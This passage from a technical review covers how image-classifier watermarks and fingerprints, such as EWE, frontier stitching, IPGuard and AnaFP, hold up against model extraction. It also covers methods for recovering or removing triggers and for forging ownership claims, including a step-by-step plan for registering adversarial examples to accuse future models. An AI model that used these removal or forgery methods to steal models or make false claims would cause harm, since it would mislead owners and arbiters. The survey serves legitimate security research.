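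SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) ]

The upper sum runs over the other inputs j in the same group as i, and the lower sum over all other inputs k. The temperature T sets how much distant points count. The loss is low when the two groups form separate clusters and high when they overlap.

Suppose a layer outputs a single number, T is 1, and four inputs give 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the marked inputs are at 0 and 1 and the target-class inputs at 2 and 3, the SNNL is about 0.38. If the groups alternate, with the marked inputs at 0 and 2, it rises to about 3.38.

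The owner picks a source class and a target class, then computes the gradient of the SNNL with respect to the source images to decide where to put the trigger. The owner places it over the area of the same shape where this gradient is largest, because changes there most affect how much the groups overlap.

**Adjusting the marked inputs.** An optional step reverses the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by adding the sign step instead of subtracting it:

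x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

This adjustment raises the loss for the target class t, whereas an attacker would lower it. The owner computes the gradient on a separate, clean model, so a model without the watermark becomes less likely to give the adjusted input the target label. Training then teaches the watermarked model to give that label anyway.

In the three-class example from earlier sections, the model initially gives class C a probability of about 1.3%. A targeted step with ε = 0.15 raises this to 9.5%, and the reversed step lowers it to 0.2%. If C were the owner's target, the reversed step would make an ordinary model even less likely to output it by accident.

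EWE alternates these steps with FGSM steps that increase the SNNL, which makes the marked inputs easier to entangle with the target class. The two aims can conflict, so Jia and colleagues take more steps of the first kind. They chose FGSM over an iterative attack because they expected its effect to transfer better to other models.

**Training.** The owner trains on r batches of ordinary data with cross-entropy alone, then on one batch that combines marked inputs with ordinary inputs of the target class. All inputs in that batch have the target label, and the loss is

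cross-entropy − κ · (sum of the SNNL over the layers)

Because of the minus sign, training increases the overlap. A larger κ or a smaller r makes the watermark more durable but the model less accurate. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, extraction could remove the watermark when r was above 3, and accuracy dropped sharply when r was below 1.

A thief who queries the model never sees its internal layers, so entanglement can help only if it changes the model's answers to ordinary inputs in ways that the copy learns.

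### How much of the watermark survives

Jia and colleagues tested EWE against a thief who knew the network's architecture and used the victim model to label that model's original training data. Their baseline was trained on the same kind of marked inputs, but with cross-entropy alone. The table shows how often each model gave the target label to marked inputs, minus how often a model without a watermark did.

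| Dataset | Baseline, victim | Baseline, copy | EWE, victim | EWE, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% |
| Fashion MNIST | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, ResNet | 75.60% | 5.68% | 94.24% | 24.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 19.90% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 8.37% | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% |

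(Speech Commands contains recordings of single spoken words. A ResNet is a deep network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.)

After extraction, watermark success averaged 38.39% for EWE and 5.77% for the baseline. EWE's success rate ranged from 18.74% on CIFAR-10 to 65.68% on MNIST, though the paper's text gives the range as 18% to 60%, which doesn't match its table. EWE made the victim models 0.81 percentage points less accurate than the baseline on average, and 3.31 points less accurate in the worst case, the ResNet on Fashion MNIST.

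The two CIFAR rows are weaker evidence about extraction because the baseline watermark barely worked there even before extraction, so there was little to remove. EWE's success rate on the CIFAR-10 victim was only 25.74%.

Results also varied a lot between runs. On Speech Commands, EWE copies had a mean of 41.65% and a standard deviation of 22.39 points. An owner usually has one model to protect, and its watermark could do much worse than average.

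Jia and colleagues tried to remove the watermark after extraction by pruning the copy's least active neurons, but watermark success fell below 20% only after accuracy had dropped by more than 40 percentage points. A thief who knew the trigger but not the two classes could instead guess the classes and train the copy to separate them. On Fashion MNIST, which has ten classes and therefore 90 possible pairs, this lowered watermark success from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a correct one.

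### How many queries prove ownership

Jia and colleagues use a t-test to compare the suspect model's success rate on marked inputs with the rate expected from an innocent model. They assume that an innocent model gives the target label no more often than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. For a claim at 95% confidence, they calculate that 30 queries are enough if the success rate is above 23%. At 18.74%, the lowest rate in the table, the owner needs just under 100. (The table's figures already have the innocent model's rate subtracted, so the raw rate may be higher and the owner may need fewer queries.)

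An exact calculation gives a similar picture. If an innocent model matches each of n triggers independently with probability p₀, the chance of at least m matches is

P = Σ C(n, j) · p₀ʲ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summing j from m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers from n. With 100 triggers and ten classes, 16 matches are enough to bring P below 5%. A copy with a success rate of 18.74% would produce about 19 matches on average, but would still fall short of 16 about one time in five.

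Poursiami and colleagues use this test with a random label for each trigger. The probability p₀ is then one divided by the number of classes, even if the innocent model favours some classes on strange inputs. They checked this with 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not contain the watermark being tested. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the owner needs at least 11 matches to keep the false-claim rate below 1%. False claims occurred in 0.93% of the MNIST trials.

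EWE gives all its triggers the same label, so this guarantee doesn't apply. If an unwatermarked model puts most of the marked inputs in the target class, many triggers match at once. Lukas and colleagues measured how often unwatermarked models matched randomly generated trigger sets, and set each method's threshold to limit false claims to 5%. For EWE on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 5.2%, so the 10% that Jia and colleagues assumed was cautious. On ImageNet it was 16.4%, although random guessing would match 0.1%. With Adi and colleagues' random labels, the ImageNet threshold was 0.7%. An owner using EWE with many classes should therefore measure how often real unwatermarked models match the triggers, rather than assume a rate.

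### Deeper networks and later tests

EWE works less well on ResNets. Jia and colleagues think this is because marked images share almost no features with the target class, and a ResNet's shortcut connections make the two groups easier to separate. Forcing the groups together can make the model misclassify ordinary images, so for ResNets they took the marked images from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10. EWE also does worse as the number of classes grows, and training uses 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

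Lukas and colleagues tested EWE and ten other watermarks against a wide range of removal attacks, and none resisted them all. EWE was among the hardest to remove. It survived when the thief trained a new model from scratch on the victim's answers, but not when the thief started from a model already trained on other images and fine-tuned it on those answers.

Lukas and colleagues call the second attack transfer learning, but their result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' report that EWE survives transfer learning, because the two tests were different. Jia and colleagues took a copy that already contained the watermark and retrained it to recognise a different set of traffic signs. Lukas and colleagues' attack started from a model that had never contained the watermark.

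The information the thief receives matters a great deal too. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, retested EWE on ResNet-18 networks, with 50,000 queries per copy. In every case, the victim had given the chosen label for all its triggers. The table shows the success rate on the copies:

| Watermark | CIFAR-10, full probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, full probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels only |
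|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.20% | 0.00% | 34.69% | 0.00% |
| EWE | 15.00% | 0.60% | 50.76% | 3.62% |
| T2S | 99.87% | 97.56% | 95.42% | 68.68% |

EWE's 15.00% on CIFAR-10 with full probabilities is close to Jia and colleagues' result, but it falls almost to zero with labels alone. This suggests that the entangled watermark transfers to the copy mainly through small differences in the probabilities, which labels leave out. A service that returns only labels would therefore make its EWE watermark much less useful.

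EWE and Content did far better against a thief who had no real images and made 20 million queries with synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10, EWE reached 87.40% and Content 84.80%. This may be because synthetic images fall well outside the ordinary data, which would fit the lesson of the two-input network, but Mei and colleagues did not test that explanation.

T2S simulates model theft during training by alternating between two steps. It first trains a copy on the model's outputs for ordinary images. It then measures the copy's error on the triggers and backpropagates that error through the copy's training step to the model's weights. This adjusts the model so that other models trained on its ordinary outputs also learn the trigger.

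T2S is still weaker when the thief's training differs from the rehearsal. Success on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.53% when the copy was a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and to 73.87% when a smaller network learned from the true labels as well as the model's answers. *MEA-Defender* (2024), which proposes another extraction-resistant watermark, also found higher success when the copy had the victim's architecture.

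A durable watermark may make the model easier to attack. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) argues that a trigger survives model extraction only if its wrong labels distort the decision boundary, and that this distortion conflicts with resistance to adversarial examples. In its tests, training on the triggers after every ordinary batch produced the highest watermark success on stolen copies, but the model generalised much worse on one of its classes.

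## Whether adversarial search can reveal a trigger

Jia and colleagues looked for an EWE trigger by running an adversarial attack on a stolen copy of a watermarked model. The search failed, and they concluded that methods for making adversarial examples can't detect EWE watermarks. One failed search is weak evidence for such a general claim. Later methods have recovered visible features of EWE's marked images, though from the watermarked model itself, not a copy.

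### The blank-image experiment

Jia and colleagues started from a blank image and used JSMA, which changes the pixels that most favour a chosen class, to push it into the target class. They compared the results with whole marked images by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖₂ · ‖b‖₂)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two images. The similarity is 1 if one image is just a brighter version of the other, and 0 if no pixel is lit in both.

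The attack's images had an average similarity of about 0.3 to the marked images. This was apparently worse than noise, since an image with every pixel drawn uniformly at random could reach about 0.4.

### Why noise scored higher

Pixel values are never negative, so two unrelated images usually have a positive similarity. Suppose a marked image has n pixels, of which a fraction q are white and the rest black. A uniform random pixel averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3, so for a large image

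similarity to noise ≈ (qn/2) / (√(qn) · √(n/3)) ≈ 0.87√q

A score of 0.4 therefore needs only about 21% of the pixels to be white, which is plausible for a handwritten digit with a small square added. The noise contains no information about the trigger.

The table shows how similar other images would be to a hypothetical marked image of 784 pixels, 167 of them white. Nine of the white pixels form a 3 × 3 trigger, the size that Jia and colleagues used in another MNIST test. The last column gives the similarity after subtracting each image's average brightness.

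| Image compared with the marked image | Similarity | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.40 | 0 |
| 32 white pixels in random places | 0.09 | 0 |
| The exact trigger on a black background | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| The same digit without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.97 |

(The figures for random images are averages.)

A search that found only the exact trigger would score 0.23 on the experiment's measure, which is worse than noise and worse than the attack's actual result. An ordinary digit would score 0.97 while revealing nothing about the trigger. Subtracting the average puts the exact trigger above noise, but the digit still dominates the score. Comparing only the area that contains the trigger would be more informative.

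Noise is also a poor baseline for JSMA, which changed only about 32 pixels in its original MNIST tests. If it turned 32 pixels white here, a similarity of 0.3 would mean that about 22 of them were also white in the marked image, compared with 7 expected by chance. Jia and colleagues don't report how many pixels the attack changed, so their 0.3 could be well above chance. Even if so, the overlap might come from the digit rather than the trigger.

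### Many inputs reach the target class

Even if the comparison had been sound and the attack's images were unlike the marked ones, this would be little evidence about other searches. The target class contains all its ordinary members and adversarial examples made from every other class, so the marked images are a small part of it. JSMA stops at the first input that gets the target label, and its objective does not favour marked images.

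The two-input network from the previous section shows how the starting point matters. Its trigger is x₂ = −1, and an ordinary input belongs to class 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. When x₂ is between −2 and 0 and x₁ is positive, the watermarked network's score simplifies to x₁ − x₂ − 1. Two searches for class 1 that follow the gradient then go as follows:

| Start | Score at start | Gradient | Reaches the boundary at |
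|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.2, −0.2) | −0.6 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The first search moves away from the trigger value and ends at the ordinary boundary. The second moves towards the trigger value but stops halfway, because the network already outputs class 1 there. Both searches need a change of the same size, so preferring small changes would not distinguish them.

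Starting from a blank image adds a difficulty specific to EWE. EWE's trigger appears only on images of one source class, so the model may not respond to it on an empty background, even if the attacker draws the exact square.

### Neural Cleanse: one pattern for many inputs

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for finding backdoors, searches for a single pattern that works on many images, as a trigger often does. For a suspected target class t, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

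x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues) describes the method as minimising L(x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁ over a set of images. The first term pushes all the images towards class t, and the second keeps the mask m small. The search is repeated for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is the suspected target, and its pattern is the candidate trigger.

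Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index to measure how far a class stands out, and a value above 2 counts as detection. On Fashion MNIST, Jia and colleagues report an index of 8.84 for the baseline watermark and 1.24 for EWE, averaged over five runs, so Neural Cleanse detected the baseline but did not detect EWE. The candidate pattern it produced for EWE also did not look like the trigger.

They give three reasons:

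- Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every other class, while EWE marks images from only one.
- It assumes a small change, while EWE's marked images can differ from ordinary ones by any amount, and can even come from another dataset.
- Entanglement leaves the distances between classes almost unchanged. In their plots of the last hidden layer, the baseline watermark drew the source and target classes together, and EWE did not.

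The first two reasons can't explain the gap between 8.84 and 1.24 if the baseline used the same kind of marked images, as it did in the extraction tests. Only the third reason distinguishes the two methods. The second may still matter for other watermarks. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse also failed to detect its watermark, and attributes this to the method's assumption that triggers are small.

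Neural Cleanse can also fail because of poor optimisation. Tao and colleagues found that optimising the mask and the pattern together often leaves it far from the smallest solution. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it had to change 725 pixels to get 66% of the images in the plane class classified as "dog", while their own method reached 83% with 39 pixels. They did not test EWE, so their results don't show whether a better optimiser would have raised its index above 2.

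The same experiments show why finding a small pattern doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. No one had planted anything in that CIFAR-10 network. On a normally trained ImageNet network, a pattern of 822 pixels made the model label 70% of unseen turtle photographs "kangaroo". Patterns like these arise from features the network learned by itself, and a search for a planted trigger can find one of them instead.

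### Recovering marked images from the model's weights and statistics

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, call EWE's own recovery test "naive". Their method, Dehydra, also uses running averages of internal activity stored in the stolen model. Many networks record these averages during training, and they include activity from the marked images. Dehydra looks for inputs that get the target label and produce activity similar to the averages.

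They tested it on ten watermarks, including EWE, and compared it with an adapted Neural Cleanse and with DeepInversion, a method for reconstructing typical training images. On CIFAR-10 with EWE, the three searches found different things:

- Neural Cleanse returned meaningless patterns that looked much alike for different watermarks. Lu and colleagues interpret them as universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a classifier on many images.
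- DeepInversion returned realistic frogs, the ordinary members of the target class.
- Dehydra returned images with white patches like those in EWE's marked images.

Neural Cleanse, DeepInversion and Dehydra all recovered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, but only Dehydra's resemble the watermark. That resemblance is a visual judgement, though a second test supports it. Lu and colleagues retrained the model to stop giving the target label to the inputs each search had recovered, then tested it on the real triggers. EWE's score was 98.4% after Neural Cleanse, 99.0% after DeepInversion and 48.2% after Dehydra. The retraining had the same aim each time, so the drop after Dehydra suggests that it had recovered something specific to the watermark.

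Lu and colleagues rescaled these scores so that 50% marks the highest trigger success rate they would expect from an innocent model. If that threshold were 5%, for example, a score of 48.2% would mean that about 2% of triggers still worked, and a score of 98.4% would mean that about 97% did.

Dehydra also worked without any outside images. In that setting, EWE's score again fell to 48.2%, and the model's ordinary accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 90.7%. Dehydra also removed the piracy-resistant watermark that Neural Cleanse had missed.

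But these tests attacked the watermarked model directly, whereas Jia and colleagues searched a copy. This difference could decide whether the search succeeds. If a thief trains the copy only on ordinary images, its stored averages describe only those images, so it lacks the information Dehydra mainly relies on. Its weights may still hold some trace of the trigger, since EWE survives extraction to a degree. Dehydra's success is therefore strong evidence that a trigger does not stay secret when the original weights leak, but much weaker evidence that it can be recovered from an extracted copy.

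### A substitute may be enough

A thief may not need the exact trigger. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, point out that networks generalise, so many "approximate keys" also produce the chosen label. They measured how much random noise they could add to a trigger before it stopped working. Of the ten existing watermarks they tested on CIFAR-10, EWE tolerated the most noise, with a standard deviation of 0.386, while the least tolerant stopped working at 0.037.

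This tolerance helps an owner whose queries get compressed or blurred, but it also gives a search a larger target. For a 6 × 6 colour patch, which has 108 values, Qiu and colleagues' own method reduced the tolerated noise from 0.357 to 0.036. The volume of patterns within that distance shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷. (Volume is only a rough guide, because not every pattern at a given distance works and a gradient search doesn't sample them at random.)

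They then ran Dehydra and two other methods that reconstruct substitute triggers, MOTH and FeatureRE. Every watermark started with 100% of its real triggers working. The table shows the percentage that still worked on CIFAR-10 after each method tried to remove the watermark, averaged over three runs.

| Watermark | Noise tolerated | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
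| EWE | 0.386 | 4.67% | 20.67% | 95.33% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.114 | 88.67% | 62.67% | 97.67% |
| ISSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 0.037 | 4.33% | 79.00% | 85.67% |
| SEW | 0.036 | 98.67% | 97.67% | 98.33% |

EWE's row is the clearest reason not to generalise from one search. FeatureRE left the watermark almost intact, and that result alone would have suggested that EWE's trigger was safe, but Dehydra nearly erased the watermark. MOTH's result of 20.67% lies between the two and could still support an ownership claim under the test described earlier.

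Qiu and colleagues argue that a watermark is harder to remove when it tolerates less noise. SEW's comparison supports this, because the same kind of patch fell to between 2.67% and 8.00% without the added training. But tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because Dehydra removed ISSBA, which tolerates almost as little noise as SEW, while exponential weighting tolerates three times as much and survived all three methods fairly well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a watermark matter too.

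All these attacks were on the watermarked model itself, and Qiu and colleagues left extraction out of their tests. (Two of them also helped to develop Dehydra.)

### When the thief knows the method

A thief might know that the owner used EWE but not know the trigger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermarks against such an adversary, who has the model's weights and some test images. The adversary trains a generator to imitate the known method's triggers. Because the target class is secret, the adversary does this for every class.

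In one of their tests, the adversary trained a fresh copy on the watermarked model's answers, with or without the imitations as counterexamples. This makes it the closest of the later tests to the situation EWE was designed for. The table shows how often EWE's real triggers still worked on the copy:

| Training of the copy | MNIST | GTSRB (traffic signs) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without imitation triggers | 99.93% | 75.78% | 52.02% |
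| With imitation triggers | 96.20% | 25.00% | 37.62% |

The imitations made a large difference on GTSRB but hardly any on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues found some EWE watermarks too weak to support an ownership claim even before any attack. Imitations did not help when the adversary retrained the watermarked GTSRB model instead of copying it, as 33.59% of triggers survived with imitations and 27.34% without.

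Lee and colleagues say their adaptive attacks break all eleven watermarks. For copying, that conclusion depends on requiring 80% of triggers to work, a demanding standard. If 25% of triggers worked on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, that would still be good evidence of theft, provided innocent models rarely gave the target label.

The generators imitated noise triggers well but did badly with triggers made of added text or symbols. A poor result for the adversary may therefore be due to a weak generator, just as a model's high accuracy under attack may be due to a weak attack.

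### Recognising the trigger when the owner uses it

Even if no search can find the trigger, the owner has to include it in queries to test a suspected copy for the watermark. A thief who runs the copy as an online service could watch for unusual inputs and answer them at random, without reconstructing the trigger.

Jia and colleagues tested two standard anomaly detectors on Fashion MNIST. The detectors caught 99.93% and 92.82% of EWE's marked images, but also flagged enough ordinary images to lower the service's accuracy by 7.00 and 8.64 percentage points. Jia and colleagues consider this loss too large for the thief to accept.

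Lee and colleagues set their detector to flag at most 0.1% of the ordinary images used to build it. On an even mix of EWE triggers and other ordinary images, its accuracy was 98.55% on MNIST and 92.19% on GTSRB, but only 52.47% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 50%. Detection may therefore harm ordinary users less than Jia and colleagues found, at least for simple images on which a trigger stands out.

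## Adversarial examples as proof of ownership, and false claims made with them

Adversarial examples can replace invented triggers as the secret inputs an owner uses to identify a model. In frontier stitching, the owner trains the model to classify them correctly, and this unusual resistance becomes the watermark. In fingerprinting, the owner leaves the model unchanged and identifies copies by the errors they share with it. However, anyone with access to a model's gradients can make adversarial examples, including someone who wants to claim a model that isn't theirs.

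### Frontier stitching

In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) take images that the model classifies correctly and move each one towards a decision boundary with an FGSM step. Half of the images they keep are "true adversaries", which the model now misclassifies, and the rest are "false adversaries", which it still classifies correctly. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it classifies them all correctly, and keeps the set as a secret key.

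Unlike an ordinary trigger, each key input has its correct label. If a suspect model resists adversarial examples that fool ordinary models, that is evidence of copying. The method therefore works only if the true adversaries transfer to ordinary models. The false adversaries limit how far fine-tuning moves the boundary.

To decide how many matches prove copying, Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an innocent model has an even chance of getting each key input right, because each one lies so close to a boundary that only two classes are plausible. With 100 inputs, such a model would make 41 or fewer errors 4.4% of the time, and 42 or fewer 6.7% of the time. To keep false claims below 5%, the owner should therefore accuse a model only if it gets at least 59 right. (The paper's text allows 42 errors, but its algorithm correctly requires fewer than 42.)

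The even-chance assumption favours the owner. A model that isn't a copy may well classify all 50 false adversaries correctly, since they are slightly altered images that the original model could still classify. Nine correct answers among the true adversaries would then be enough for a false accusation. In tests on three kinds of MNIST network, perturbations of 0.025 and 0.1 led to some false accusations, while a perturbation of 0.5, half the full brightness range, led to none. Adversarially trained models are harder to judge because they could match the key without being copies.

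The watermark survived most attempts to remove it from an exact copy of the model. A convolutional network still classified about 96 of the 100 key inputs correctly with 75% of its weights pruned. A recurrent network classified only about 40 correctly with half of its weights pruned, although its accuracy on ordinary digits was still 98.7%. Retraining on 1,000 new adversarial examples never removed the watermark from two of the networks and removed it from the recurrent one in about 12% of attempts.

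Le Merrer and colleagues left model extraction to future work. Lee and colleagues later trained new models on the outputs of models with this watermark. In the new models, 70% of the triggers still worked on GTSRB, but only 23% worked on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10, below the 59% that the original test requires.

### Fingerprints near the boundary

Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't lower the model's accuracy, and an owner can make one for a model already in use. The owner chooses some inputs, records the labels the finished model gives them, and counts how often a suspect model gives the same labels. Ordinary photographs are unsuitable because all accurate models give most of them the same labels.

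A good fingerprint must be robust, meaning it survives changes a thief makes to the copied model, and unique, meaning independently trained models don't match it. Uniqueness is demanding because Sun and colleagues count a model as independently trained even if it differs from the original only in its random starting weights.

These two aims conflict, as the three-class example from earlier sections shows. In that example, the nearest adversarial example to (0, 0) is (0.12, 0.16), where B ties with A. Suppose the owner multiplies this perturbation by some factor so that the model labels the resulting point B, and uses that point as a fingerprint. A thief fine-tunes a copy of the model, lowering B's logit by 0.1 everywhere. Someone else independently trains a model whose logit for B is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. The other logits are the same in all three models.

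| Factor | Owner's model | Thief's copy | Independent model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | B | A | A | misses the copy |
| 1.35 | B | B | A | correct |
| 1.50 | B | B | B | accuses an innocent model |

In *IPGuard*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) therefore look for points near the boundary but not on it, by following a gradient from an initial input. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, IPGuard doesn't try to keep the change small, because a fingerprint doesn't have to pass for an ordinary image. This cuts the time per point on an ImageNet model to about 76 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. FGSM is also fast, but its examples tend to land too far from the boundary.

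Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on copies they had fine-tuned, retrained or compressed, with two versions of each change. They report that it identified these copies and did not wrongly flag any of dozens of other models. They did not test copies trained from scratch on the original model's answers, and such copies later proved much harder to identify.

### Conferrable examples

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum took a different approach in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2020). A conferrable example is a targeted adversarial example that transfers to stolen copies but not to independently trained models. To find one, the owner trains some copies on the protected model's answers and some independent models on the true labels. In outline, the owner then searches for an input that minimises

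loss on the owner's model + loss on the copies − loss on the independent models

where each loss measures how far a model is from giving the chosen wrong label. The poor transfer of targeted errors is a nuisance for most attackers, but here the owner wants the error to get lost on independent models and to survive only on copies.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, rebuilt this method and measured how well honest fingerprints separate the two groups:

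| Dataset | Highest match rate, independent models | Lowest match rate, copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 87% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 14% | 46% |
| CelebA (face attributes) | 21% | 36% |

Anyone judging a claim has to set a threshold between these rates. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 28% would catch nearly every copy but might also flag a model that wasn't copied if it matched slightly more often. A threshold of 87% would avoid such false accusations, but a thief could evade it by changing the copy a little. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two groups' rates, here 57.5%, the most sensible threshold.

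The gap in the table may be wider than an owner would see in practice. The researchers made these copies by fine-tuning the protected model on its own answers, so the copies were very similar to it. A thief who trained a new model from scratch would probably match fewer of the fingerprints. On CelebA, the gap is only 15 percentage points even with these close copies.

### Calculating the distance

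Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, replace trial and error with a formula for the distance. Their method, AnaFP, starts from training images that the model classifies by a wide margin. It uses Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack to find the smallest perturbation δ\* that changes the label, then multiplies δ\* by a factor τ. The factor should satisfy

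1 + 2e / (c‖δ\*‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ\*‖)

The symbols have these meanings:

- e is the most that any logit changes at the fingerprint when a thief modifies the model.
- c is the length of the gradient of the gap between the two tied logits, measured at the boundary.
- m is the smallest lead that the original class has in any independent model at the unaltered image.
- L is the fastest rate at which an independent model's logits change between the image and the fingerprint.

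The lower bound is for robustness. Moving past the boundary by (τ − 1)‖δ\*‖ gives the new label a lead of about c(τ − 1)‖δ\*‖. A thief's changes could lower the new label's logit by e and raise the original label's by e, so the lead must exceed 2e.

The upper bound is for uniqueness. Over a distance of τ‖δ\*‖, an independent model's logit for the original class can fall by at most Lτ‖δ\*‖, and another class's logit can rise by at most the same amount. The model keeps the original label if these two changes add up to less than m.

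In the three-class example, e is 0.1, c is 5 and ‖δ\*‖ is 0.2, so τ must be more than 1.2. The independent model has a lead of 1 at the origin, and its logits change at a rate of about 4.56 in this direction, so τ must be less than 0.55. No factor satisfies both conditions, so AnaFP would discard this image, although a factor of 1.35 worked in the table above. The upper bound is conservative because it assumes both logits move in the worst direction at the full rate.

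If the independent model's lead were 3 instead of 1, the upper bound would rise to about 1.64. AnaFP would then choose a factor of about 1.42, which leaves the most room on both sides. AnaFP therefore starts from images with a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, images with a margin of at least 5 produced 57 usable fingerprints, those with margins between 2.5 and 5 produced 3, and those below 2.5 produced none.

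Nobody can measure e, m and L over every possible copy and independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six models of each kind. Settings close to the worst case left no usable fingerprints on CIFAR-10. The median values of m and L gave 56 fingerprints, but about half of the independent models then have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, so the bounds no longer guarantee uniqueness. They work more as a way to choose promising points.

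The robustness guarantee also has gaps. The lower bound assumes the decision boundary is flat, and the proof compares only the new label with the original one. A thief's changes could make a third class score higher than both, and the copy would then no longer match the fingerprint.

AnaFP still did better than six other fingerprinting methods in most tests. The next table shows its results on CIFAR-10 for different changes to the stolen model. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

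| Change to the stolen model | AnaFP | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.616 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.596 |

Distillation trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs, much as model extraction does. At one threshold, AnaFP flagged 80% of distilled copies but also 22% of independent models. On CIFAR-100, its distillation score was only 0.596. A match would therefore be weak evidence against someone suspected of extracting a model, even if the accuser was honest.

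### Forging a trigger set

A test based on labels shows that a model assigns certain labels, but not how it came to assign them. A forger can therefore run a targeted attack on someone else's model and present the results as a secret trigger set. The attack requires no training and leaves the model unchanged. For an ordinary watermark, the forged images can look like harmless photographs from outside the model's task, such as apples that a CIFAR-10 model labels "airplane".

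Lee and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on 55 watermarked models, made with eleven methods on five datasets. They assumed that a thief would first try to remove the owner's watermark by training a fresh copy on the stolen model's outputs. The thief would then forge triggers by using the copy's gradients to alter ordinary images until the copy gave them the labels the thief had chosen. On 23 of the 55 models, the forged triggers worked at least 20 percentage points more often than the owner's. This count leaves out copies that had lost more than 5% of their accuracy.

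That figure understates how often forging itself succeeded. If the less accurate copies are included, at least 94% of the forged triggers worked in 48 of the 55 cases. In some cases the owner's watermark had also survived, so neither side had a clear advantage. On GTSRB with triggers from an unrelated domain, for example, both sides' triggers worked every time.

Lee and colleagues suggest a judge could settle such a tie by asking both sides for an equally good model without a watermark. The real owner may still have the version from before watermarking, while a thief who stole the watermarked version doesn't. This test can't settle disputes over fingerprints, because a fingerprinted model has no earlier unmarked version. It also assumes the owner trained and kept an unmarked model, but an owner who watermarked from the start of training may not have one.

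Similar forgeries may be possible for language models. An owner could fingerprint a model by optimising the wording of a prompt until the model gives an unusual answer that the owner has chosen, but someone with access to another developer's model could do the same and claim the model as their own.

### Registering the forgery in advance

The cryptographic commitment that Adi and colleagues proposed stops this kind of forgery if it has a trusted timestamp and the owner publishes it before releasing the model. A forger who needs the finished model to make adversarial examples can only register them after the release. If both sides present working triggers, the judge can accept the claim with the earlier date.

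But a forger may not need the suspect model at all. Liu and colleagues show that someone can prepare a claim against models that don't exist yet, in these steps:

1. Train a model for a common task, on data similar to what others will use.
2. Train several more models for the same task, and make adversarial examples that fool all of them in the same way.
3. Register the first model together with these examples and their wrong labels.
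4. Wait for someone else to train a model for the task, then accuse them of theft.

If the examples transfer, the new model gives the registered labels even though it has no connection to the forger's model. The timestamp is genuine and earlier than anything the accused can show. It proves when the forger chose the inputs, but not that other models would normally classify them correctly.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 forged triggers, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. They took repeated sign steps, as in BIM, on the combined loss of all the forger's models. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the accused model had a different architecture from the forger's and was trained on different images from the same dataset. They also accused Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service whose architecture and training data they did not know.

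The table shows how often the accused model gave the registered labels. The figure in brackets is the strictest of the three thresholds considered, which is the lowest match rate among real copies.

| Method imitated | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' triggers | untargeted | 94.3% (48%) | 72.6% (32%) | 68.4% (59%) |
| EWE | targeted | 69.3% (64%) | 87.6% (63%) | 68.0% (2%) |
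| Conferrable examples | untargeted | 94.3% (87%) | 72.6% (46%) | 68.4% (36%) |
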